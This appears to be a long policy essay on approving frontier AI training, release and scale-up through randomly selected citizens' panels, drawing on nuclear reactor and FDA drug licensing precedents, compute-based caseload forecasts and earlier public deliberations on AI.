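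A cumulative trigger closes this gap by comparing the current number of users with the number at the last approval. If approval at 1 million users covered growth up to 2 million, the developer would need a new approval to go past 2 million, however small the steps. The product growing by 20 per cent a month would need three approvals in its first year. The panel's workload depends on the multiple chosen. Between 1 million and 500 million users, a developer would need eight approvals if each covered a doubling, but only two if each covered a tenfold increase.

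Access can also grow in several ways at once. If a developer adds 40 per cent more users, lets each of them use 40 per cent more tokens, and lets the model work unattended for 40 per cent longer, none of these figures doubles, but multiplied together they amount to a 2.7-fold increase. A law could set a limit on this combined figure. The measure would be crude, since longer unattended work might be far more dangerous than a few more customers, but a regulator could at least use it to tell that something substantial had changed.

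The count would have to carry over from one version of a model to the next. Otherwise, a developer could get a new allowance by issuing an update, and Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months. The law would also have to cover people who use a model through another company's product. Anthropic is working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into their tools, so one new customer could bring in thousands of users.

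### Harm before the panel decides

One objection to waiting until wider access to seek a panel's approval is that the first users may already have done harm. The usual reply is that a small first stage limits the harm, because few people have access and the developer can vet and monitor them.

Project Glasswing supports this reply only in part. The people who got in through the vendor reportedly did no hacking, but they had access from the first day, and Anthropic had not chosen them. The risk of a leak also grows with every organisation that joins. If each had a hypothetical 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 40 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. This suggests that a panel should examine the partners' security before it lets the group grow.

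Anthropic did not release Fable 5 to a small group first. The Glasswing partners had used a model without Fable 5's safeguards, so their experience could not show whether those safeguards would hold. Anthropic could have offered Fable 5 first to, say, 100,000 volunteers and paid outside researchers to attack it. Those researchers might well have found the same jailbreak that Amazon did, and a pause to fix it would have affected far fewer people.

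Every extra stage takes time, and delay has its own risks. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If a panel spent most of that period on small trials, many defenders would still be waiting for access when attackers got a comparable model. A law could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for each decision and giving defenders access first, as Project Glasswing did.

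Widening access in small stages gives little protection against a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen, so a panel would have to reject such a model before release.

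## What the licensing of reactors and medicines shows

Governments have licensed nuclear reactors and medicines in stages for decades. In the United States, a company needs permission before it starts building a reactor. A drug company can invent a molecule without permission, but needs permission to test it on people and again to sell it. Reactor licensing is therefore the closer precedent for approving AI training, and drug licensing is the closer precedent for decisions about a model that already exists.

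### Two permits for one reactor

According to Third Way, 98 per cent of operating American nuclear plants got their licences through an older, two-step process. The first step is a construction permit, which lets a company build a reactor but not run it. The company gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a preliminary safety report on a design that may still change. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* explains that the staff examine the site's geology and surrounding population, the plant's expected response to hypothetical accidents, and the emergency plans. In the second step, the company applies for an operating licence with a final safety report on the final design.

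The public has had more say over construction permits than over operating licences. The law requires a hearing before every construction permit. As the backgrounder described the process in 2020, a board of one lawyer and two technical experts ran this hearing, and members of the public could submit statements or ask to take part as full parties. The NRC held a hearing before an operating licence only if someone with an interest in the outcome requested it.

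The Supreme Court has considered how sure a regulator must be at the first step of licensing. The case began in 1956, when a company applied to build a new type of reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. That August the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued a provisional construction permit without a public hearing, although its own safety advisers had been noncommittal. Three trade unions objected. After long hearings the commission kept the permit, finding reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run safely at the site. It admitted that nobody had yet positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant radioactive material, but it expected research to settle the matter before the reactor started.

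In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the unions argued that the commission had to be as certain that a reactor was safe before construction as before operation. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority disagreed, reasoning that reactor technology was changing fast and engineers might solve a problem during construction. Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive plant that goes unused.

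The majority replied that the law forbade the commission from considering the company's investment, and that the company was building at its own risk. The reactor would also reach full power only in steps, with a public hearing at each step. Industry witnesses had complained to Congress in 1954 that a company might build a reactor and then be unable to run it, but Congress left that part of the bill unchanged.

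### A finished plant that never opened

The main dispute over the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, was still unresolved at the second step. The Long Island Power Authority puts the first cost estimate at $65 million, while the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power* gives $75 million. The Long Island Lighting Company finished the plant in 1984, more than ten years late, at a cost of about $5.5 billion. In July 1985 it received a licence to test the reactor at 5 per cent of full power.

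By then the dispute was about evacuation. Since 1980 the NRC had required a satisfactory emergency plan before issuing a new operating licence. Suffolk County and then New York State refused to help write one, because they believed nobody could evacuate the area safely. In late 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that a utility could write its own plan, on the assumption that local governments would cooperate in a real emergency. An NRC commissioner defended the change in a letter, saying that it set criteria for judging substitute plans and did not let plants open without adequate ones.

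The state did not give way, and in May 1988 the company agreed in principle to sell the plant to New York for $1. *New York Agrees to Scuttle Never-Used Nuclear Plant* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that, in return, the company could raise its customers' electricity rates by 5 per cent a year for at least three years, and perhaps for seven more. Ten such increases would raise rates by 63 per cent in total.

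On April 20, 1989, the NRC voted 4 to 0 to let Shoreham run at full power, although the company had already agreed not to. Lochbaum (2012), in *Fission Stories #74*, puts the cost of decommissioning the plant at nearly $1 billion.

Douglas's warning fits the NRC's conduct fairly well, since the agency relaxed a rule that was preventing a finished plant from getting its licence. But the agency may have had a good reason, because the old rule let a county block any plant by declining to plan for an accident. One case is not enough to tell whether the agency acted under pressure or out of honest disagreement.

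Shoreham is better evidence that the pressure can be resisted. The county and state governments turned down a plant worth billions, and they answered to the people who lived near it. Public opinion had also changed during construction. An environmental lawyer quoted by the Los Angeles Times thought events would have gone differently without the Chernobyl disaster. A citizens' panel might likewise approve a training run and then, with good reason, refuse release because of an accident with another developer's model.

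The dispute also came to a head later than it needed to, since people knew before the reactor was built that Long Island has water on three sides.

### One licence before construction

In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence, which covers construction and operation. Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan* explains that the aim was to settle safety questions at the start. Before it builds anything, the company has to provide essentially the same information as for an operating licence. The licence also lists the tests the finished plant must pass and the results that count as a pass.

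After construction, the NRC checks those results before allowing the plant to operate. Members of the public can get another hearing then only if they show that the plant has not met, or will not meet, the agreed criteria. They can't reopen the question of whether the plant should exist.

Companies can settle some questions even earlier. An early site permit, valid for 10 to 20 years, covers the location and any obstacles to an emergency plan before anyone has chosen a reactor. A company can also have a standard design certified for 15 years and use it at several sites. If early site permits had existed in the 1960s, the argument over evacuating Long Island might have happened before anyone spent billions.

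A combined licence would suit frontier AI poorly because it depends on a nearly complete design. Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from its drawings, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only by training it. A panel could still set some requirements in advance, for example by stating before training how well the finished model's safeguards must perform. But it would need to keep the right to refuse release over a danger that nobody had listed, which an AI equivalent of the combined licence would take away.

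### Moving the public hearing

In 2026 the NRC changed when the public takes part in reactor licensing. *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule the agency published in April, removed the remaining links between the mandatory hearing and the findings the agency must make before issuing a licence. The hearing used to take place after the staff had finished their technical work, and its purpose was to check that work. Since June, under the NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), it has taken place about 30 days after the agency accepts a complete application. A facilitator on the agency's staff now runs it to exchange information and collect the public's views.

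The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) argues that its new form of compulsory hearing gives people a real chance to contribute, because recent hearings let them read the documents but not take part. Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* objects that the hearing now comes before any safety review exists and that its outcome isn't binding. Both points are fair. A citizens' panel that met only once, at the start, could influence what the experts investigate but couldn't respond to what they found.

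The agency still holds separate hearings for people who contest a specific issue, and these have often taken years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that a new rule aims to finish most of them in about a year. Even the six months targeted for the simplest cases would be slow for frontier AI. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC is also narrowing the work of its independent expert committee to concentrate on new designs and the most important safety issues. A lay body with limited time could narrow its work in a similar way.

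### From the first human trial to the pharmacy

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls new medicines through what they call approval regulation. A regulator requires a company to test a product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on. The testing requirement and the approval decision strengthen each other. Companies follow the testing rules because they need approval, and the regulator can judge the product because the tests follow its rules.

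A company first tests a new molecule on animals. Before the company can study the molecule in people, the FDA must recognise it as an "investigational new drug". Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in people who have the disease. The company then submits a huge file of results to the FDA, which decides whether the company may sell the drug.

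After approving a drug, the FDA can still require more trials, inspect factories, collect reports of side effects, change the warnings on the label or take the drug off the market.

The table matches these steps, and those for reactors, with the three decisions about a frontier model.

| Decision about a model | Closest step for a reactor | Closest step for a medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Training approval | Construction permit | None |
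| Release approval | Licence to test at low power | Permission to begin human trials |
| Scale-up approval | Permission to run at full power | Marketing approval, and later approval of new uses |

When the FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, it already has results from people who took it. A panel deciding on a model's first release has only laboratory evidence, much as the FDA does before Phase I trials. People who want "an FDA for AI" usually have release approval in mind, but if AI followed the example of medicines, the first release would be small and closely monitored, and the most demanding decision would come before general access.

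Drug trials and limited releases of AI models differ in who bears the risk. People in a drug trial volunteer for it, and most side effects harm only them. A limited release could help a user attack a hospital, harming patients who never agreed to take part.

### What happens after approval

Even a full set of trials does not guarantee a good product. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees between 2010 and 2021. The committees are made up of outside specialists, with some patient, community and industry representatives. They voted on whether to approve a new drug at 219 of the meetings, and voted against approval at 66 of those 219 (30 per cent).

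Doubts also arise about drugs already on sale. The committees voted on safety measures for approved drugs at 28 meetings, including 16 votes on labels and seven on whether to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. Another eight votes were on whether to withdraw drugs, or particular uses of them, that the FDA had approved early, on incomplete evidence. The committees favoured withdrawal in four of those eight.

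Early evidence is often a stand-in for the outcome people care about. A cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink, because measuring whether patients live longer takes much more time. A model's score on a hacking test is also a stand-in. Doctors can eventually check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, but researchers have little comparable experience of how test scores relate to large-scale harm from AI.

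Regulators often deal with such gaps by approving a product on condition that the company does more research, but companies are slow to comply. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 research commitments (31 per cent). They were this slow even though drug companies have good reason to please the FDA, which will judge their next products too. A panel that released a model to everyone in exchange for a promise of further safety tests might wait a long time for the results. It would do better to withhold wider access until the developer had finished the tests.

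### How much the committees' votes count

The FDA's advisory committees are the closest thing in this system to a lay body, but they only loosely resemble one. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports a median of 15 members per meeting, about half of them temporary. Most voters are experts. Some patient and consumer representatives also vote, on the same question as the specialists, but they represent particular interests and are not chosen by lottery. The committees' votes are advisory, which puts them at about level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale.

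The FDA nevertheless tends to do what the committees recommend. Daval and colleagues found that its actions matched 88 per cent of the committees' votes. However, the FDA eventually approved 162 of the 207 new drugs in the comparison, so a committee that always voted yes would have matched its decisions 78 per cent of the time. It is more informative to compare the approval rates, which were 97 per cent after a yes vote and 33 per cent after a no vote.

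The FDA often later approved drugs that a committee had voted against. For approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, and new evidence may have arrived in the meantime. Six drugs won a committee's support when they returned after an initial refusal, and the FDA then approved all six. A citizens' panel could also make its refusals provisional by telling the developer what evidence would change its mind.

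The high rate of agreement does not prove that the committees changed the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues suggest that members may have predicted what the agency would do anyway, or that the agency may have organised meetings to get the answer it wanted. They also did not separate the votes of patients and consumers from those of experts, so their results do not show whether the lay members made any difference.

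The FDA also decides when to consult its advisory committees. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and the agency seldom called a committee back before approving a drug that the committee had rejected. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets this as a way to gain legitimacy from the committees while avoiding scrutiny of controversial reversals. In the best-known dispute, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers had voted against it almost unanimously. A citizens' panel with only advisory power could expect similar treatment, which is a reason to specify in law when it meets.

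### Where frontier AI fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this kind of approval would work for frontier AI in its present state. One difficulty is that the regulator needs to know what it is approving, and models keep changing after release. Another company can also build a model into a product with different safeguards, so evidence about one version may be of little use in judging the next. A drug's molecule, by contrast, stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so doctors can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took it.

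The harms of AI are also much less certain than those of drugs. Drug regulators know where to look for most of the danger. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have established ways to measure the damage and estimate its probability. With AI, people may be able to name a possible harm but not estimate its probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. They may also fail to think of the harm at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to regulators' stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, when the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that imagining a terrible outcome does not by itself justify the strictest possible rule.

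Finally, an AI model can cause harm even where it has not been approved. An abandoned drug usually poses no threat, but someone can steal an unreleased model and run it. A model that one country refuses may also appear in another and cause damage across borders. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules would matter far more for AI than for medicines. They also ask whether development is dangerous enough that approval should come before a large training run, a step the FDA has never had to take.

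Enforcement would be harder as well. The FDA sees a company's trials at about the same time as the company does, and doctors and insurers help keep unapproved drugs out of ordinary use. AI has few such institutions. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while only a few outside evaluators now work inside AI companies.

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the government act only after a drug was on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and did not require companies to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Countries also learned from one another, and Europe moved towards the stricter American standards rather than weakening them. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning from experience has a serious weakness when the risk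 is catastrophic, because the first failure might already do the damage that regulation was meant to prevent.

### Which lessons transfer

Separating an early decision from a later one would work well for frontier AI. Approval to train a model should not guarantee approval to release it, just as a construction permit did not guarantee an operating licence. A legal ban on considering the developer's costs would help keep the decisions separate. Sortition adds a protection that the NRC lacks, because a new group of citizens, with no earlier decision of their own to defend, could decide on release.

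The Shoreham case also suggests that every question people can already answer should be asked at the first step. For a training run, these include whether the developer can keep the weights secure, who would respond to an accident, and whether the public wants models of that size. Questions about what the model can do have to wait until it has been trained.

Increasing a reactor's power in steps is a good precedent for gradually widening access to models that are safe to try on a small scale. The rule that drug companies must register a study before they start it is a good precedent for safety tests. If AI developers had to register their tests too, a panel would know which results were missing.

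A reactor design certification can stay valid for 15 years because the design does not change, but an approval for a frontier model would need to lapse after a few months or a substantial change to the model. When the FDA approves a medicine, it can often estimate from trials how many patients will suffer a known side effect. Nobody can yet give a citizens' panel a comparable figure for the worst harms from a frontier model, so its members would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept as well as how much risk.

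## How many decisions a part-time panel could take

Most members of a citizens' panel have jobs or families, so they can meet only part-time. Whether they have enough time to decide every application depends on how many arrive in a year and how long members spend on each.

### Training runs above a fixed threshold

*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A notable model is one that is highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or otherwise important. These running totals imply about 68 new models a year from 2027 to 2029. The projection mostly extends past trends in spending, chips and the number of models. The total for 2030 would be 61 if investment were much weaker and 528 if it were much stronger.

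*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. The median total rises by 17 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. Kumar and Manning estimated how much computing power the world would use for AI, set aside a share for training, and divided that share among large and small models as developers had done from 2017 to 2023.

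In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP but only two above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Those three models are just enough to reach the bottom of Kumar and Manning's forecast of 3 to 11 by the end of 2025.

One reason is that OpenAI pre-trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of the company's chips for three months, while post-training offered similar gains with much less compute. The chip shortage has since eased, so the low count in 2025 is weak evidence that the later forecasts are too high.

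Both forecasts cover publicly known models, but training approval would also apply to runs that fail or produce a model for internal use only. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. At the speed assumed earlier for the 90-day run, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in under two days. If OpenAI used a tenth of this capacity for runs of exactly that size, it alone would file about 21 applications a year.

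### A threshold that follows the largest model

A law could instead require approval for any model trained with at least a set fraction of the compute used for the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning forecast the caseload for three such fractions. The table also shows what each threshold would be if the largest run were Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Share of the largest model's compute | Threshold in FLOP | Median cases a year | 90% range, 2025 to 2028 |
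|---|---|---|---|
| About 32% | 1.6 × 10^26 | About 7 | 2 to 17 |
| 10% | 5 × 10^25 | About 15 | 6 to 35 |
| About 3% | 1.6 × 10^25 | 21 to 22 | 11 to 55 |

The medians stay roughly level from year to year because the threshold rises with the largest model's compute. Suppose the largest model takes 20 per cent of all training compute in a year, and models with at least a tenth of its compute, including the largest itself, take 90 per cent. Together those models use 4.5 times as much compute as the largest one, so if they average 30 per cent of its compute, there are 15 of them. If developers then use four times as much compute and divide it the same way, every model uses four times as much and there are still 15 above the threshold. A fixed threshold would cover more models, because smaller ones would pass it as compute increased.

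A part-time panel works only if a few developers continue to do most of the training. In Epoch AI's median scenario, 11 models a year would be trained with more than a tenth of the largest model's compute by 2030, compared with 56 in its most expansive scenario.

The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run. Companies often keep this secret, and Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are typically off by a factor of about 2.2. An error that large could easily put a model on the wrong side of the narrowest of the three thresholds, so developers would have to report their compute to the regulator. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for three months at a time, which would at least let companies know whether their model was above it when they applied.

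### Releases in 2026

A panel that approved releases would have more cases to decide than the training forecasts suggest, because one training run can lead to several products. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, since the company made R1 by further training V3, but DeepSeek released them separately.

OpenAI and Anthropic alone had at least eight major releases between February and November 2026.

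| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex |
| March 5 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 |
| April 7 | Anthropic | Mythos Preview, for selected partners |
| April 23 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 |
| June 9 | Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Late June | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, for vetted organisations at first |
| By mid-November | Anthropic | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| By mid-November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra |

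This count is a minimum because it treats Fable and Mythos as one case each time and leaves out Anthropic's Opus models and every other developer. Fifteen cases a year is a cautious planning figure for a country that hosts several leading companies.

A law could reduce the number of cases by requiring approval only for a model that is more capable overall than all earlier ones. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one capability score, recorded four new highs between February 5 and June 9, or one about every 41 days. At that pace the panel would get about nine cases a year. But the rule would exempt a model that was slightly weaker overall and better at one dangerous task.

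### Requests to widen access

The caseload for scale-up approval depends almost entirely on the trigger lawmakers choose. If five products each grew from 1 million to 500 million users in a year, the panel would have 40 cases if it had to approve every doubling, but 10 if it had to approve every tenfold increase.

The number of decisions also depends on what triggers a review. Of the five changes to Mythos and Fable access compared earlier, the panel would have reviewed one under a rule that covered only safeguards, and could have reviewed all five under a rule that also covered new users. Most developers would probably bring it fewer decisions, since few have split access to one model among so many groups.

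### How long a decision takes

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes citizens' assemblies of about 100 people that meet for about 20 days on weighty and complex questions. Smaller citizens' councils often have 15 members and last one or two days. The Snohomish County assembly on AI took about 25 hours per member, which is closer to the length of a council.

Suppose a panel meets for two eight-hour days a month, or 192 hours over 24 days a year. The table shows how many cases it could decide, and how many panels a country would need for 15 cases a year or for the 68 training runs implied by Epoch AI's median projection.

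| Time for each case | Cases per panel each year | Panels for 15 cases | Panels for 68 cases | Months to decide one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 12 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 days | 6 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 60 hours (7.5 days) | 3 | 5 | 23 | About 4 |
| 20 days | 1 | 15 | 68 | 10 |

Sixty hours per case is an assumption, chosen to give members more than twice as long as the Snohomish assembly had. A standing panel could save some of that time, because members would need to learn only once how developers train and test models. If this learning took 20 of the 60 hours, the panel could decide four cases in its first year instead of three, and four panels could handle 15 cases.

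Delay is a harder problem than the yearly total. On the schedule above, a panel would meet for about two days if it had the 30 days that the American order of June 2026 allows for early government access. To spend 60 hours on the case, it would have to meet nearly two days a week, and a 20-day assembly would take up almost every working day of the month. Members would also need the test results at the start, when testers might still be producing them.

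Ovadya and colleagues list speed among the questions for deciding how much power to give a lay body. Emergencies count against giving it more power, but regular deadlines are less of an obstacle because organisers can design a process to fit them and start it automatically. If the release date is known, organisers could recruit and teach members before the developer applies, and use the 30 days only for the model itself.

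### Adding panels or days

Running several panels in parallel is the simplest way to handle more cases without giving each one less time. Five panels of 40 people meeting 24 days a year would total 4,800 member-days, or $960,000 in payments to members at an assumed $200 a day. Organisers would also have to pay for venues, travel, childcare, facilitators and experts. Even if the total were ten times higher, at $9.6 million, developers could afford to cover it through application fees. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, which is about $9.6 million every two hours.

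Recruitment would be a larger task. Kyi and colleagues report that one assembly usually takes 10,000 to 30,000 invitations, so five panels would need 50,000 to 150,000. Each panel would also want time with the same few independent testers. Recorded briefings would help, but members could not ask the testers questions during them.

Parallel panels may also disagree. If 70 per cent of randomly drawn panels would approve a borderline model, two panels considering it separately would reach different verdicts 42 per cent of the time. A developer whose model was rejected would have good reason to complain if a rival's similar model was approved. Common written standards would reduce these disagreements, and assigning cases by lottery would stop companies from choosing a friendly panel.

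Applications will not arrive evenly either. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out 16 days apart. If 15 cases a year arrived at random, three or more would arrive in about 13 per cent of months. A country with two panels, each able to take one case a month, would fall behind once or twice a year. With a third panel, that would happen about once every two years, but some panels would often have nothing to do.

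Each panel could instead meet more often. Members who served full time for 220 days could spend 60 hours on each of 29 cases. But few people can leave their work or their children for a year, so a full-time panel would probably resemble the population less. Kyi and colleagues suggest paying for travel, childcare and time off work, and note that remote meetings can help people with limited mobility. Full-time members would also get to know the companies and their lobbyists. Meeting four days a month is a more realistic compromise, which would double the number of 60-hour cases to six a year, though each would still take about two months.

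### Sending the panel fewer cases

Officials could screen applications and pass on only the difficult ones. If they passed on three of 15 cases, one part-time panel could spend 60 hours on each. This would be cheap and fast, but it would give officials control over which cases citizens see, much as the FDA controls when its advisory committees meet. The panel would also lose the automatic trigger that defines level 4 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, unless the law set the screening criteria in advance, such as a test score above a published limit.

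Members could check the officials' work by reviewing randomly chosen applications that officials had not sent them. If they reviewed one a year and officials had wrongly cleared one of the other 12 applications, members would have only about an 8 per cent chance of picking it.

A higher compute threshold would shrink the caseload without giving officials any discretion, but only temporarily. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 27 above 10^27 by the end of 2028. Making the threshold ten times higher would therefore delay a caseload of that size by about two years. The panel would also never review models below the threshold, some of which might be dangerous because of better data or post-training.

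Citizens could also decide on whole classes of models. Kyi and colleagues recommend that assemblies on consent to data collection decide by purpose, such as advertising, because a separate assembly for each company would be hard to organise. An AI panel could similarly set conditions for all models that pass a certain hacking test, and Ovadya and colleagues' framework allows such a decision to bind for a fixed period. But a panel that met two days a month would need ten months to spend 20 days on the question. If it had started in February 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex was new, it would have finished in November, after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

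## Which questions randomly selected citizens can judge

Officials could give a citizens' panel plenty of time and still ask a question its members cannot answer. Most panels on AI so far have asked members what rules or principles they want. An Austrian study of 43 people, none chosen by lottery, is the closest anyone has come to testing a verdict on a single system.

### Panels that gave advice

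In the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, 40 randomly selected adults met by video over eight days. They questioned eight computer scientists and AI ethicists about systems that use search histories, health records, pictures of faces and government data. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) reports that most members wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is accountable when AI causes harm. They also agreed that a system that violates people's rights does serious harm even if it is "technically correct". By the end, nearly all rated their own knowledge as good enough to tell someone what AI is and does, which is a modest standard.

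An early British pilot, the People's Panel for AI, considered actual products. Its organisers recruited members through roadshows in community centres, not by lottery, and trained them for two days. Technology businesses and researchers then pitched their ideas in four sessions and discussed the members' questions and concerns. The panel's role was consultative, and the businesses did not need its permission.

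For the assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, the EPFL AI Center wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. 734 people replied, and 177 of them were willing to give up four days. A weighted draw then picked 40 of those volunteers. People with a higher education made up 44 per cent of those who replied, 49 per cent of the volunteers and 37.5 per cent of the final 40. People on the political right made up 11 per cent of those who replied, 7 per cent of the volunteers and 8 per cent of the final 40. Nobody can make the same comparison for the nine in ten who did not reply.

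The Swiss members met for four full days over two weekends. Their proposals included a federal AI office and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. The 39 who answered an exit survey reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. The EPFL AI Center did not compare them with similar people who did not take part, so the cause of the change is unclear.

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an exercise with control groups. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, respectively. If the lab asked everyone a yes-or-no question afterwards, a gap of about 9 percentage points between the national participants and their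 control group would be unlikely to arise by chance. For the smaller Colorado groups, the gap would have to be about 18 points.

A control group can show that deliberation changed people's opinions, but not that the new opinions were better. The Colorado law covers systems that make predictions about people, such as whether someone will repay a loan, not the generative systems that frontier developers build.

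A month later the lab and companies including Meta and Microsoft ran a forum on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from nationally representative samples in the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of medical and financial uses, but open to them if, for example, the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. Scale-up approval would raise much the same question, since it also concerns extra powers and the conditions attached to them. But these participants were judging a whole class of products, as were the 550 people who discussed wearable devices in the lab's *AI Wearables*, a project with Meta.

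Advising on principles is easier than deciding whether to approve a model, because an adviser can say that AI must be secure and leave someone else to work out whether a particular system is secure enough. No known study has asked randomly selected citizens to approve or refuse a particular frontier model.

### A verdict on one system

The Austrian study, *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), concerned a much simpler system. It asked people with little or no knowledge of machine learning whether Austria's public employment agency should use software that scored job-seekers' chances of finding work. The software existed, but the agency had shelved it in 2021 over privacy objections before using it. Twelve participants decided alone, in sessions of about an hour. The other 31 met in eight groups of three to five, for 90 to 120 minutes. The researchers recruited participants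 through civil society organisations, an employment agency, public calls and their own contacts.

Participants could ask for any of 36 printed explanations, which covered the software's data, how it calculated a score, how staff would use it and why the agency wanted it. Seven of the eight groups voted against using the software.

In one of those groups, a member who had been in favour read how the software weighted people's traits and told the others that it favoured men and counted caring duties only for women. The member thought this belonged to a time "that should be long gone". Three of the group's four members moved from yes to no. The members learned how the software worked from the explanation, and they needed no technical training to decide that it was unacceptable.

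The groups did worse than people working alone on technical questions. Everyone answered four multiple-choice questions about a fictional job-seeker, such as whether he could appeal and whether the software would rate his chances as high, medium or low. People in groups got about two right on average, and people working alone got about three. Random guessing would get 1.7 right on average. None of the groups calculated the man's exact score, though people working alone often did. The comparison is not entirely fair, because all but one of those working alone had been to university, compared with about half of those in groups.

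Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how much they had understood. Only one group approved the software, and two of its members rated their understanding at 4 out of 5 even though each had answered just one question correctly. That group had read little about how the software weighted people's traits. One member switched to yes for the sake of "an overall solution", and another voted yes while still inclined to say no.

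In one of the groups that rejected the software, three of the five members supported it in an anonymous ballot afterwards. A citizens' panel should therefore vote in secret. A secret vote would not have changed the result in the group that approved the software, because all four of its members also supported it anonymously.

These results apply only partly to frontier models. The Austrian software used a fairly simple statistical formula, and the researchers could print its weights on a sheet of paper. No such printout could show panel members whether a frontier model would help someone make a pathogen, so they would have to rely on what testers told them.

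Juries are a closer precedent in one respect, because courts ask randomly selected people to decide a single case after hearing technical testimony. In 1996 the psychologist Joel Cooper and colleagues published an experiment in which mock jurors watched a trial about exposure to industrial chemicals. An expert's credentials made the jurors more likely to believe the testimony, but only when it was hard to follow. If panel members behave the same way, they will rely most on a tester's reputation when the test results are hardest to understand.

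### Four tasks

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a blog post from August 2026, divides the work of governing AI into four tasks. It describes assemblies as well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately. It leaves the diagnosis of technical incidents to experts because that takes speed and specialised knowledge. Officials would respond to emergencies within limits that an assembly had set beforehand.

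The post argues for its claims without testing them. Its main example is the French climate convention, which turned a target for cutting emissions into policies while discussing who should bear the burden. This example supports the claim about values, but the post gives no example of an assembly that reviewed an institution's conduct.

A request for approval combines the first two tasks. The table shows how experts and members could divide the work at each approval point.

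| Decision | What experts should establish first | What a panel could judge | What it could review later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | How good the developer's security is, and how accurate its past forecasts were | Whether to accept a run whose results are hard to predict | Whether the developer paused when it had promised to |
| Release | What the model can do, and how often its safeguards fail | Whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, and who would bear it | Whether anyone withheld a known problem from the panel |
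| Scale-up | What the first users did, and how the new users would differ from them | Who should get more access, and on what conditions | Whether officials kept to the agreed limits in an emergency |

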